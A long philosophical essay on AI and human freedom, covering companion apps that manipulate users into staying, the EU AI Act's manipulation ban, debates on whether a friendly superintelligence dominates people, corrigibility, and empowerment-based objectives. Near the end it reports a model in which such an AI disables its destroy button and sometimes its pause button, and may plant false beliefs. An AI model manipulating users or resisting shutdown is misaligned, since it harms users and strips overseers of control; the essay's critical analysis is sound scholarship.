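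In "The Power to Nudge" (2017), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt accepts that uncontrolled steering would threaten freedom in this sense, but denies that nudging has to be uncontrolled. He argues that a government does not impose an alien will on anyone if it nudges openly and voters can stop it. He adds that public nudges can limit the power of companies, which already steer people in ways that nobody else can see or check. Most companion apps do not meet his conditions, because their users cannot inspect the design or vote on it. Users have some control because they can stop using the app, but a manipulative farewell is designed to weaken that control.

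A third position is that manipulation is wrong for reasons largely unrelated to confinement. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but corrupts how she reaches decisions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, describing coercion as forcibly restricting a person's decisions and manipulation as deliberately getting around her ability to reason. The paper holds that manipulation is a harm in itself even if it fails, because the attempt does not respect her as someone who can decide for herself.

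In Google DeepMind's experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, the number of manipulative tactics an AI used did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. An app that pleads with users at every goodbye may therefore keep fewer of them than an app that uses one effective tactic. This is a practical reason to distinguish attempts at manipulation from successful manipulation.

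This third position best explains Jessie. Her replies treat people badly, but calling them imprisonment would be an exaggeration. The position fits Maya less well if she keeps packing her bag and never reaches the bus. The AI has still manipulated her, but the manipulation now keeps her there as a lock would, and a rule against imprisonment that ignored this would miss what matters most to her. Manipulation seems to become imprisonment when her attempts to leave reliably fail for reasons she would reject if she understood them.

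### What the EU AI Act forbids

European Union law already bans some manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has nothing to do with article 5 of the European Convention, has applied since February 2025, and an amending law in July 2026 left its wording unchanged. In the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban has four parts:

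1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Lawyers disagree about how much intent this requires. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) takes the guidance to mean that manipulative techniques are banned only if the system's provider or user intends significant harm. It adds that manipulation for a person's own benefit, or to offer a better service, might then be allowed. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the legislators extended the ban to distortion that a system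 causes without anyone intending it. That reading fits the words "or the effect" better. The word "purposefully" could still help a company that never told its chatbot to plead with users to stay. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Commission may not count incidental manipulation.

Jessie's hook would be hard to punish under this article. It may well be manipulative, and it keeps people chatting after they had decided to leave, but another 82 seconds of chat is not significant harm. A stronger case would involve a user who lost sleep, money or friends because an app kept drawing her back. Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, disability or a specific social situation. That provision might protect a lonely teenager more easily, but it has the same harm threshold.

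The threshold leaves a larger gap for someone like Maya. If she is comfortable, healthy and no poorer after 1,000 days, the AI's operator could argue that she has suffered no harm, though a court might find that losing that time to somebody else's plan was harm enough. The Act was not written to protect freedom of movement, and its list of banned practices does not include keeping people where they are.

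The article also remains largely untested in practice. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) found no reported enforcement action against any prohibited practice up to April 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, but these concerned general-purpose models' safety and training data. The AI Office supervises companion apps whose makers also built the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most of the others.

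Regulators have moved faster on a newer ban in the same article. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day, under a separate law, what they were doing about such apps. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for manipulation under article 5(1)(a).

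A designer could write a rule that is easier to check than the Act's. It would require an AI to accept a clear goodbye the first time and add only facts the person would want to know before going, such as that the last bus has left. Auditors could test this with scripted farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did. They should also record how often people who set out to leave actually go, because an AI could learn to say goodbye politely but still spend the day making people not want to leave.

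## A benevolent AI that never interferes

An AI could be so much more capable than people that it could confine any or all of them without anyone being able to stop it, yet never do so because it cares about them and wants them to live as they please. It would lock no doors, sedate nobody, tell no lies about the world outside, and let people leave the first time they said goodbye. It would pass any audit of how it treats people. Some philosophers would still say that it had made everyone unfree, although no court would find that it had imprisoned anyone.

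### Well-kept pets

In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that people might never regain control once computers had taken it. With luck, Minsky added, the machines would keep humans as pets. Many researchers have since worked on what they call the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligent AI goes on caring about human interests. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that solving this problem would not make people free. His argument has roughly these steps:

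1. People are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligent AI would have that power over everyone.
3. Making the AI friendly affects whether it uses the power, but it has the power either way.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree.
5. People have strong reasons to want to be free.
6. So if research might produce a superintelligence, people have strong reasons to stop it.

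Sparrow's argument starts from Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. He takes the second step from the people he is criticising, who expect a superintelligence to defeat any attempt to limit its power. That is why they worry about whether it would be friendly. If people could reliably restrain it, its feelings towards them would matter much less.

Most objections are to the third step. One is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was good for people, but the same could be true of a benevolent dictator. A better objection is that the AI might ask people what they wanted and do it, as civil servants carry out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow replies that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, if necessary by overthrowing it.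 An AI that listened carefully but could not be stopped would meet only the first of these conditions.

Suppose, finally, that the AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits this case stretches republican ideas to their limits, but he thinks people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. If they did, any mistake about people's interests would be locked in too.

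This concession may matter more than Sparrow allows. Simpson (2017) reports in a footnote to *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a critique of Pettit, that Pettit accepts an internal barrier as a real check on power if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. In Lehrer's example, a man with a horror of red sweets cannot bring himself to take one. An AI that was equally unable to choose to confine people would not dominate them in that respect, although anyone who could remove the inability might dominate them. Whether a friendly superintelligence must dominate people therefore depends partly on whether engineers can build such an inability into it.

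Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners. They would have little reason to pander if they were certain that it would stay kind, so this part of his case depends on people having some doubt about how the AI will behave in the future.

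### Should people want it to exist?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply in the same journal, AI & Society, Luck (2024) largely grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and asks whether they should therefore want it not to exist. Luck tests this step by applying it to God, understood as a being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI. People could not control God, vote God out of office or meet God as an equal. If Sparrow's reasoning is sound, they should hope that God does not exist, and anyone who hopes that God does exist must reject one of its premises.

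Luck finds no relevant difference between God and the AI. Sparrow had wondered, for example, whether an AI with built-in limits on its desires would still be an agent. But a perfectly good God could not have immoral desires either, and a decent person may be incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and neither seems less of an agent as a result.

Luck then challenges the assumption that people should want to be as free as possible. In one imagined future, luxury corrupts humanity, and people set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a threat. An AI that cannot act against human interests lets this happen. In another future, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though that AI dominates people. Similarly, the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some power that their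 children cannot control, because the children would lose care and intimacy without it. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which allows someone to dominate them for the right reasons.

The story of the aliens shows that it can be good for someone to have the power to stop humanity, but it gives less support to leaving that power uncontrolled. Police officers can stop a murderer even though courts oversee them. Luck avoids this objection by supposing that humanity as a whole is set on the crime, so any human check would fail, but few decisions are like that. In most cases people would do better with an AI whose mistakes they could correct, including mistakes about when to interfere.

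Luck and Sparrow disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become its pets. They disagree mainly about how much freedom is worth compared with other goods. Luck's reply doesn't show that people living under a friendly AI would be free.

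### Kindly masters and a gentle giant

Anyone arguing that people under such an AI would be free has to reject the first step of Sparrow's argument. The best-known support for that step is the example of the kindly master. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) point out that some slave-owners in the American South and some nineteenth-century husbands were kind, while others were cruel. The slave of a kind master was better off than the slave of a cruel one, but he could still do as he liked only while his master stayed kind.

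In his 2026 paper, Pettit uses the example of Nora and her husband Torvald, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and culture of the time give Torvald power over Nora. Suppose he feels only goodwill towards her and even regrets having this power. Niko Kolodny thinks the wrong is subordination, in which case Torvald's attitude would be enough to put it right. If the wrong is domination, only a change in Nora's legal and social position would help.

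Kolodny's view gives little support to critics of a friendly AI. He holds that people can be subordinated only to other individual human beings, and that ranking a person below a collective body such as a state would be a kind of category mistake. He would presumably say the same about an AI. The AI could also avoid acting like a superior by never using its power or taking pride in it.

Matthew Kramer, whose definition of unfreedom came up in the case of sedated patients, gives an example that supports the opposite view. He imagines a gentle giant who could easily overpower everyone around him but prefers to live alone, foraging and meditating. According to Simpson, Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that this makes them less free. Kramer and Carter think power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely, and Carter says the same about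 the captive with a friendly jailer. The giant is very unlikely to interfere, so on this view his neighbours lose almost no freedom.

This is a reasonable thing to say about a hermit, but it applies less well to an AI. The giant keeps out of people's way and will eventually die, whereas a superintelligence might run the power stations and hospitals and might never die. If it had a one in a thousand chance each year of turning against people, the chance of its doing so would be about 5 per cent over 50 years and about 63 per cent over 1,000 years. On those assumptions, Carter and Kramer could agree that later generations had lost a good deal of freedom. The true annual chance might be far lower, but there is no long record of other superintelligences from which to estimate it.

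Pettit accepts that probability matters but thinks it is not all that matters. He distinguishes between an existing agent who could interfere with you and one who might someday exist. In both cases you should worry more as interference becomes more likely, but in the first you can also complain that you are already in somebody's power. A friendly superintelligence that already exists gives people both reasons for concern, while one that someone might build next year gives them only the concern about how likely interference is.

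It is hard to prove that this second complaint is more than a worry about risk. It seems strongest when the powerful party could easily change its mind, as Torvald could after one bad evening, and weaker the closer the AI comes to being unable to turn against people. But Pettit could say that an AI with that inability no longer has the power.

### Three masters and a café

Simpson objects more radically that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to control the slave alone, but any two could together. If one of them is hostile and looking for a partner, the slave plainly depends on the goodwill of the other two. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated even when all three are kind, since only their goodwill protects him.

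The same reasoning applies outside slavery. Simpson describes a Dalit, a man from the group once called "untouchable", drawing water at a village well in India. The villagers have sincerely given up their belief in caste, and he no longer thinks about the danger. But they could still attack him together if they changed their minds, and only their convictions prevent it. Anyone who lives among other people is in a similar position.

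Pettit's usual remedy is a state that protects individuals and is itself controlled by its citizens. Simpson replies that if citizens can resist the state by acting together, they can also act together against any one person, and if they can't, the state dominates everyone. He concludes that people can be free while depending on the good character of others, and that Pettit's requirement of outside control must be abandoned.

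If nobody has ever had this kind of freedom, an AI could not take it away, and that would badly damage Sparrow's argument. If having decent neighbours is enough to make people free, having a decent AI might be enough too.

Lovett and Pettit answer that a collection of people who might team up does not yet have the power of a team. A woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of the people who live nearby could overpower her. But two who wanted to could not do it together unless each knew about the other's wish and they shared a plan. By contrast, if a white customer in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century told a black customer to leave, the other white customers would back him up, and all of them know it. They therefore dominate the black customer even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

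The same conditions explain how citizens can control a government without dominating one another. Protesters can expect support if the government breaks the constitution, but citizens have no shared plan for persecuting a particular neighbour. In 2026 Pettit added a comparison with drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

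This is a good answer to the claim that every crowd dominates everyone in it, but it leaves an awkward case, which Lovett and Pettit acknowledge. Three kind masters who have never discussed the matter might be able to agree on a plan within minutes. Their slave would have good reason to fear them, though strictly they would not dominate him until they could act together. It seems odd for his freedom to depend on whether they have had that conversation.

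Lovett and Pettit's answer also makes the friendly superintelligence a much clearer case of domination than a crowd, because a superintelligence can act without a partner or a signal from anyone else. If they are right, Sparrow's argument still applies to it despite Simpson's objection.

### Whose will is it?

A storm can trap people indoors without dominating them, because it has no will. If an AI is more like a storm than a master, Sparrow's argument fails at the second step.

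Pettit describes an agent as a system that can reliably achieve its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world. He doesn't mention feelings or consciousness, and he counts states and companies as agents. A superintelligence that made its own plans would easily qualify as an agent. It would also meet his condition that a dominating agent must know about its power, unless its makers had kept it from knowing what it could do.

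A program that scores applications for benefits is less like an agent. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) argues that AI systems in areas such as healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration already dominate people, because citizens depend on them for things they need to take part in society and have no effective way to hold anyone to account for the results. If a system wrongly denies someone medical treatment, for example, that person may be unable to work.

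Sources differ somewhat on whether the AI or its developers dominate people. Maas's published abstract describes a relation between the AI and the person subject to it, while Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, says that developers dominate the people who use their systems or are affected by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) allows for both, since its basic definition covers power held by "agents or systems".

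It makes more sense to blame the developers of a scoring program and the officials who use it than the program itself. They can change the program, overrule it and answer complaints. This stops being true if an AI becomes so capable that its makers cannot correct it. They may still be to blame for building it, but the AI, rather than its makers, would have power over people.

### Contestation, shutdown and shared power

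Maas argues that an AI can still dominate people even if it explains its decisions to them. He gives the example of a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They understand him better, but they still cannot make him take account of their interests. Inviting the public to help design AI systems has the same weakness if developers can ignore what people say. Maas wants laws that give this participation "teeth", and Hamilton likewise argues that people are not fully free unless they can hold algorithms and their developers to account.

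Such laws assume that people can understand what they are contesting and enforce the result. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, examines what happens when they can't. Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited legal role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or replace it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is trying to do its job.

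The arrangement still fails four of the paper's six tests, including non-domination, for structural reasons. Legislators can oversee a central bank even though they know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, because they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and change the bank's mandate. With a superintelligence, they might have the same powers on paper but be unable to judge when to use them or to make the AI comply. Rost thinks that better institutions alone could not solve this problem, and that philosophers would first have to work out what it means to contest a decision when one side is so much more capable.

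An off switch looks like a simpler form of control. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Rost lists several ways a superintelligence might come to be corrigible:

- It might value accepting correction, or reason its way to the conclusion that it should.
- Its design might make resistance impossible, however capable it was.
- It might not be capable enough to resist.

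On Pettit's account, only the second and third possibilities would give people real control. In the first, the AI lets people switch it off only because it thinks it should, like a master who promises to free his slaves whenever they ask. The slaves are better off with the promise, but they depend on him to keep it. Rost reports that nobody has shown how to achieve the second in a system this capable, and the third would mean that the system was not the superintelligence in question.

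Even a perfect off switch would not be enough, because somebody has to control it. If one company could switch the AI off or direct it as it liked, people would be in the company's power instead of the AI's. They would need courts, elections or some other means of controlling the company.

Several AIs might also keep one another in check, an idea Rost suggests for further study. Lovett and Pettit's conditions for a capable team suggest that two AIs would be a poor check on each other if they could communicate privately and each could predict that the other would cooperate. Copies of the same model might be able to do this more easily than the neighbours in the park. People would also have to rely on one AI to protect them from another.

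Pettit's recent work suggests a more limited remedy that bears directly on imprisonment. He separates three powers a state may hold over its citizens. Corralling power lets it force people to live within its borders or stop them leaving, discriminatory power lets it treat similar people differently, and discretionary power lets it choose whatever general laws it likes. Pettit thinks corralling power is fairly easy to deal with, because citizens can uphold a constitution that forbids the state to fence them in.

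Designers could try to prevent an AI from confining people by denying it access to door locks, border controls, transport systems and supplies of sedatives. This would go further than telling it not to use them. A superintelligence might still gain access to them, so this approach would be more reliable for less capable systems.

### Dominated but not imprisoned

To see how domination differs from imprisonment, suppose that an AI runs a town. The table compares four situations.

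| The AI and the town's exits | Has it imprisoned anyone? | Carter and Kramer | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has locked every exit | Yes | Unfree to leave | Dominated |
| The exits are open, but it would stop anyone who tried to leave | Yes, if judges follow *Meering* | Unfree to leave | Dominated |
| The exits are open and it would let anyone leave, but it could lock them at will | No | Free to leave, with some risk for the future | Dominated |
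| It cannot lock the exits, though it might one day gain the power | No | Free to leave, with some risk for the future | Not dominated, but at risk |

The second row resembles the case of HL. Judges disagreed about whether the hospital had detained him, but its staff were ready to stop him leaving. The friendly AI in the third row is able to confine people but has no intention of doing so, and neither false imprisonment nor article 5 covers the mere ability to confine someone.

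A state can also imprison a person without dominating him. Simpson notes that Pettit once wrote that imprisonment need not take away a person's freedom, and that critics think this shows his theory is not really about freedom. Pettit reasons that a state does not dominate the people it punishes if its citizens, including those people, properly control what it does. Most people would still say that a prisoner with a fair trial and a right of appeal had lost his freedom, since those safeguards constrain the state's power over him but leave him confined.

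If designers stretched the rule "do not imprison" to cover domination, the friendly AI would break it merely by existing. Its conduct is already faultless, so it could comply only by giving up its power, perhaps by shutting itself down, which might be disastrous if hospitals depended on it. The rule would also no longer distinguish between an AI that leaves the exits open and one that locks them, the difference that matters most to anyone who wants to leave. A prisoner needs someone to open the door today, while people living under a friendly AI need some way to control it, which may take years to build.

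A rule that covers only confinement has a different weakness. An AI could obey it for fifty years and then confine everyone. Laws against imprisonment work partly because a court can order the captor to release people and the police can enforce the order. Nobody could enforce such an order against this AI, so the rule would protect people only while the AI chose to follow it. The rule would also miss some earlier losses. Sparrow points out that it is harder to make plans while worrying about how a superior will react. Even with nobody confined, people might avoid criticising the AI or give up projects they thought it would dislike.

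It seems better to keep the two concerns separate. "Do not imprison" is an instruction to the AI about how to treat people, and it works best with a meaning close to the ordinary one. A requirement that no system should have uncontrolled power to confine people should apply to the developers and governments who decide what to build and what to connect it to. They would have to meet it before the AI became too capable to restrain, because after that only the AI could give up the power.

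## An AI told to preserve people's options

Whichever meaning a designer gave to "imprison", somebody would have to interpret it, and that might well be the AI. The designer could instead drop the word and have the AI protect the number of options each person has. Locking a door, sedating a patient and closing nine roads out of ten all reduce that number, whether or not a judge would call them imprisonment. This approach requires a sensible way of counting options, which economists have found hard to produce.

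### Counting Nadia's lunches

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to say which of two option sets gives a person more freedom of choice. They started from three axioms, or basic assumptions, which are easy to state for Nadia's lunch:

1. All sets with a single option tie. If Nadia can only eat at her desk, she has exactly as much freedom of choice as if she can only go to the park.
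2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

Together, these axioms imply that any consistent ranking must depend only on the number of options in each set. The desk ties with the café because each is a single option. Adding the park to both means that "desk or park" ties with "café or park". Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that all pairs tie. Since "desk or café" beats the desk alone, adding the park to both shows that three options beat two, and the same steps work for sets of any size. Pattanaik and Xu called simple counting "naive", and many economists have since tried to avoid it.

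One reason is that some options are nearly identical. If Nadia can only sit at the café's window table and someone else can only go to the park, they are equally free by a simple count of options. If both can also sit at the café's corner table, they are still equally free by that count, even though Nadia can only choose between two tables while the other person can choose between a café and a park. An AI that protected the count could close the park and put out another table.

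Other options are worthless. Sen objected that three options a person regards as bad, awful and gruesome cannot offer as much freedom as three she regards as good, excellent and superb. In 1979 the philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar point about obstacles. Communist Albania had banned religion but had very few traffic lights, so it might come out freer than Britain if you only counted how often the authorities stopped people from doing something.

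### How Carter and Sen reply

Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that the axioms conflate freedom with freedom of choice. A person can be free to do something without having any choice about it, and can gain freedom without gaining freedom of choice. This distinction is useful for thinking about confinement. If a prisoner's cell opens onto a single road that leads home, and guards make her take it, she has no more choice than when she had to stay in the cell, but she is now free to go home.

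In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter deals with near-identical options by measuring the physical extent of the actions open to a person, so a second table in the same café adds very little. He also counts options that nobody wants, arguing that people cannot foresee everything they will come to value, so freedom is worth having apart from the value of any particular option. Including unwanted options makes his measure hard to manipulate by changing what people want. The measure is less convincing about importance, since signing a marriage register matters more than walking across a field but takes much less movement.

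Sen would judge a person's options by her own preferences. That deals with the gruesome options, but an AI might be able to change those preferences. The risk is greatest if a set of options is worth only as much as the best one in it, which is how economists have usually valued such sets. On this view, Locke's man in the locked room lost nothing, because the company he wanted was in the room with him. Sen rejects this view because he thinks the options people turn down matter too.

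A compromise is to consider several preferences that a person might have. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a rule under which one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good according to each of these preferences. The result depends heavily on which preferences are listed. If the list has only one, Locke's man has again lost nothing. If it includes every conceivable preference, the rule can rank a set above a smaller set contained in it, but it can hardly compare any others. Some economists would list the preferences that a reasonable person might have, but someone would then have to specify for the AI who counts as reasonable.

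Even with an agreed list, the obvious rules conflict. In 1982 the economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden supposed that adding an option to a set increases freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already there, and otherwise makes no difference. They also accepted that all sets with only one option give equal freedom. If every reasonable person prefers a hot meal to a stale one, then a choice between the two gives more freedom than the stale meal alone, because it adds a meal someone would prefer. The stale meal alone gives as much freedom as the hot meal alone, because each is a single option. The hot meal alone gives as much freedom as the choice between the two, because adding the stale meal makes no difference. These last two comparisons imply that the stale meal alone gives as much freedom as the choice, which contradicts the first.

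Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, examine a different rule. They call an option essential if removing it would reduce the person's freedom. To compare two sets, they combine them and count how many of the essential options come from each. This rule can produce circular rankings, as in this example adapted from theirs. A town could have three slow buses, two ferries to different islands, or one fast train that would make the buses pointless. The buses rank above the ferries by three to two, and the ferries rank above the train by two to one. But the train ranks above the buses by one to nil, because the buses aren't essential once there is a train. An AI that kept replacing the town's transport with whatever this rule ranked higher would cycle through the three options forever.

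Foster also gives an example that would be a problem for any measure of option sets. Jill becomes a teacher, though she would have preferred civil engineering. In one version, her society has removed engineering from the jobs open to women. In another, a local chieftain presses her to adopt his preferences, and in a third, an official picks her job. Sen distinguishes people's opportunities from the process by which they come to choose. Counting Jill's options would show the loss of engineering in the first case, but it would miss the chieftain's pressure, and also the official's role unless somebody checked who was making the decision.

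### Power in bits

AI researchers have mostly measured options in other ways. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's "empowerment" as the most information its actions can carry into the later state of its surroundings, which is roughly how much difference the agent can make. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues described attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals.

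In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, measure people's ability to achieve goals and would make protecting that ability the AI's main objective. They define a goal as a set of possible states of the world. For example, "Daniel is at home on Sunday" is the set of all states in which he is at home on Sunday. The AI needs only a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, and does not try to guess which goals they actually have.

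A person's capability for a goal, C, is the chance that she would reach it if she pursued it, with a discount for the time it takes. Her power combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

power = log2 (the sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit is equivalent to doubling the number of goals she can reach for certain. The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be greater than 1 so that one reliable option counts for more than two doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham recommend setting it to 2.

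Ignoring the discount, suppose Daniel could be in any of eight places on Sunday, one of which is his bed in the clinic.

| Daniel's situation | Sum of squared chances | Power |
|---|---|---|
| He can get to any of the eight places for certain | 8 × 1² = 8 | 3 bits |
| He has a 50 per cent chance of reaching whichever he tries for | 8 × 0.5² = 2 | 1 bit |
| The clinic has permanently sedated him, and he will be in bed | 1² = 1 | 0 bits |
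| He has a 25 per cent chance of reaching whichever he tries for | 8 × 0.25² = 0.5 | −1 bit |
| A fair lottery decides where he goes | 8 × 0.125² = 0.125 | −3 bits |

The table also shows the reason for choosing an exponent of 2. Daniel has 3 bits with full control and 0 if the outcome is fixed. If chance decides everything, it seems natural for his value to be as far below zero as it is above zero with full control, and only an exponent of 2 gives −3.

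When every goal is either certain or impossible, the formula ranks people exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does. Its main advance is to account for reliability, so a road that Daniel can use only one day in ten counts for much less than one that is always open.

### The sedated patient's score

Heitzig and Potham do not discuss sedation, but their formula gives a sensible answer in the simplest case, where sedating Daniel takes him from 3 bits to 0. The fourth row of the table is more worrying, because when Daniel reaches his goals only a quarter of the time, he scores lower awake than sedated. With eight possible places, this happens whenever his chance of success is below about 35 per cent. An AI trying to raise his score could then keep him sedated, even though he would sometimes reach his goals awake.

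The table assumes that every course of events fulfils exactly one goal, as Heitzig and Potham recommended in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). In 2026 they require only that every state of the world fulfil at least one goal. Daniel's current state then always counts as one success, so his power cannot fall below zero. If he has a 25 per cent chance at each of eight further goals, the sum is 1.5 and he has about 0.6 bits, more than he would have if he were sedated and nothing else on the list came true.

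Unfortunately, other things on the list may come true while he is asleep. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. If Daniel then sleeps through eight days, each a new state, he fulfils nine goals, counting the present state. Someone awake who can choose between eight outcomes also has nine, so both score about 3.2 bits. Under Klyubin's measure, Daniel would score zero however eventful the week was, because nothing he did would affect it.

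This matters less if the AI compares the same eight days with and without the sedative. If Daniel were awake and could choose between two things each day, he could reach 511 states, including the present one, which gives almost 9 bits, so the AI would wake him. It might not if sedation kept him alive for longer, because 511 days asleep would score as much as those eight days awake. Discounting would reduce the advantage of the long sleep, but it would be better to count only goals whose chances of being reached depend on what Daniel does.

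### Ruth's exit and Maya's gate

It is unclear whether climbing a simulated mountain counts as reaching a goal. The climb changes a computer's memory, which is part of the world, so a goal defined as a set of world states can include it. If simulated goals count, Ruth, who could do 200 things at home and 1,000 others in the simulated city, has about 10.2 bits while the exit works. Disabling the exit leaves her with about 10.0 bits, still far more than the 7.6 she had at home.

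An AI that maximised this score would keep the exit working if nothing else changed. But it would seal the exit if that gave her 1,300 simulated things to do and leaving it open gave her only 1,200 things in total. The score would be less than a quarter of a bit higher than in the ordinary city, and she would lose everything outside, including her sister.

Refusing to count anything that happens inside a computer would also exclude writing to a friend or paying a bill online. It would be better to define the goals so that visiting a copy of her sister did not count as visiting her sister. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from how language models represent what people commonly want. They recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others, which would distort the score. The café tables raised the same problem, and a simulation can produce near-identical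 goals very easily.

The measure handles nudging better. Maya's capability for leaving the guest house depends on how well she would do if she wanted to leave, whether or not she does. Suppose she has eight goals, four of them beyond the gate. If the AI's concerts have made her happy to stay but she would still succeed whenever she tried to go, she keeps all 3 bits. If its pleading stops her 98 per cent of the time, her chance at each of the four outside goals falls to 0.02. The sum of her chances across all eight goals then falls from 8 to just over 4, and she loses almost one bit.

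The formula therefore gives different scores to two situations in which her daily chance of leaving could be the same. Like Berlin's account, it also does not count how much Locke's man enjoys the company, so an AI could not raise people's scores just by teaching them to like where they are.

For the same reason, the AI would lose nothing by changing people's goals. It could make everybody in a town want to stay there for life, and nobody's power would fall as long as anyone who did want to leave would still succeed. Preventing this would require a separate rule about manipulation. Heitzig and Potham find that their AI might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if the truth would make it harder for them to achieve their goals. To discourage this, they suggest adding a penalty for the gap between how people expect each other to behave and what the AI predicts.

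### Shorter menus and a missing button

An AI with this objective would sometimes take options away. Heitzig and Potham show that it would avoid offering a longer menu than a person can handle. In their model of human error, someone who picks the dish she wants 28 per cent of the time from a menu of eight would pick correctly 73 per cent of the time from a menu of two. Removing the six other dishes raises her score from about −0.7 bits to 0.1.

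For dinner this is considerate, and good carers do it. But the formula treats all goals alike, so it gives no special protection to the option of leaving. Leaving usually makes many other goals possible, as it does for Maya, and the formula then counts losing it as a large loss. If the list of goals contains little about life outside, though, or the AI expects a confused resident to fail at most of it, "go home" could be one of the six items the AI removes.

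Heitzig and Potham also hypothesize, but do not prove, that the AI would withhold dangerous things from people who would probably hurt themselves, because an injury would leave them with fewer options later. This reasoning could justify keeping MIG away from traffic, but it might equally justify keeping a competent adult off a mountain if the AI thought a fall likely enough.

A more reassuring prediction is that the AI will ask people to confirm orders they may have given by mistake, particularly if the result would be irreversible, but will eventually obey, since otherwise they could not achieve what they wanted. In one example, where people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, it asks once and then acts. Its eventual obedience matters because people often give up options on purpose, for instance by getting married or entering a monastery, and an AI that only protected the size of each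 person's option set would have a reason to stop them.

The AI should also make binding promises about its behaviour, because people can plan better if they know how it will respond. It is less cooperative about being shut down. In another example, people can pause the AI or destroy it. They have 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without. The AI usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of its help. It keeps the pause button if people are unlikely to use it, but tends to disable that too once the chance that they will pause it at any given opportunity exceeds roughly one in eleven.

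Sparrow would have expected this. The AI leaves people in control only while their control improves the score, and it decides what the score is. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour should count as undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases their measure of people's combined power. Anyone who doubts that measure will want the button most in these cases.

### Trading one person's freedom for another's

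An AI that serves many people must combine their individual scores, and Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to the people with the lowest scores. A setting written ξ (the Greek letter xi) determines how much extra. They prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to a group of others who also start with 1 bit can make up for it, provided the group has at most 2^ξ − 1 people.

With ξ at 1, the example value in their earlier paper, this protects a person only against a trade with one other person. Suppose three people can each reach two goals for certain. The AI could increase the group's score by sedating one of them if that let the other two reach eight goals each. To protect one person against a trade with everyone else on Earth, a designer would have to set ξ to about 33.

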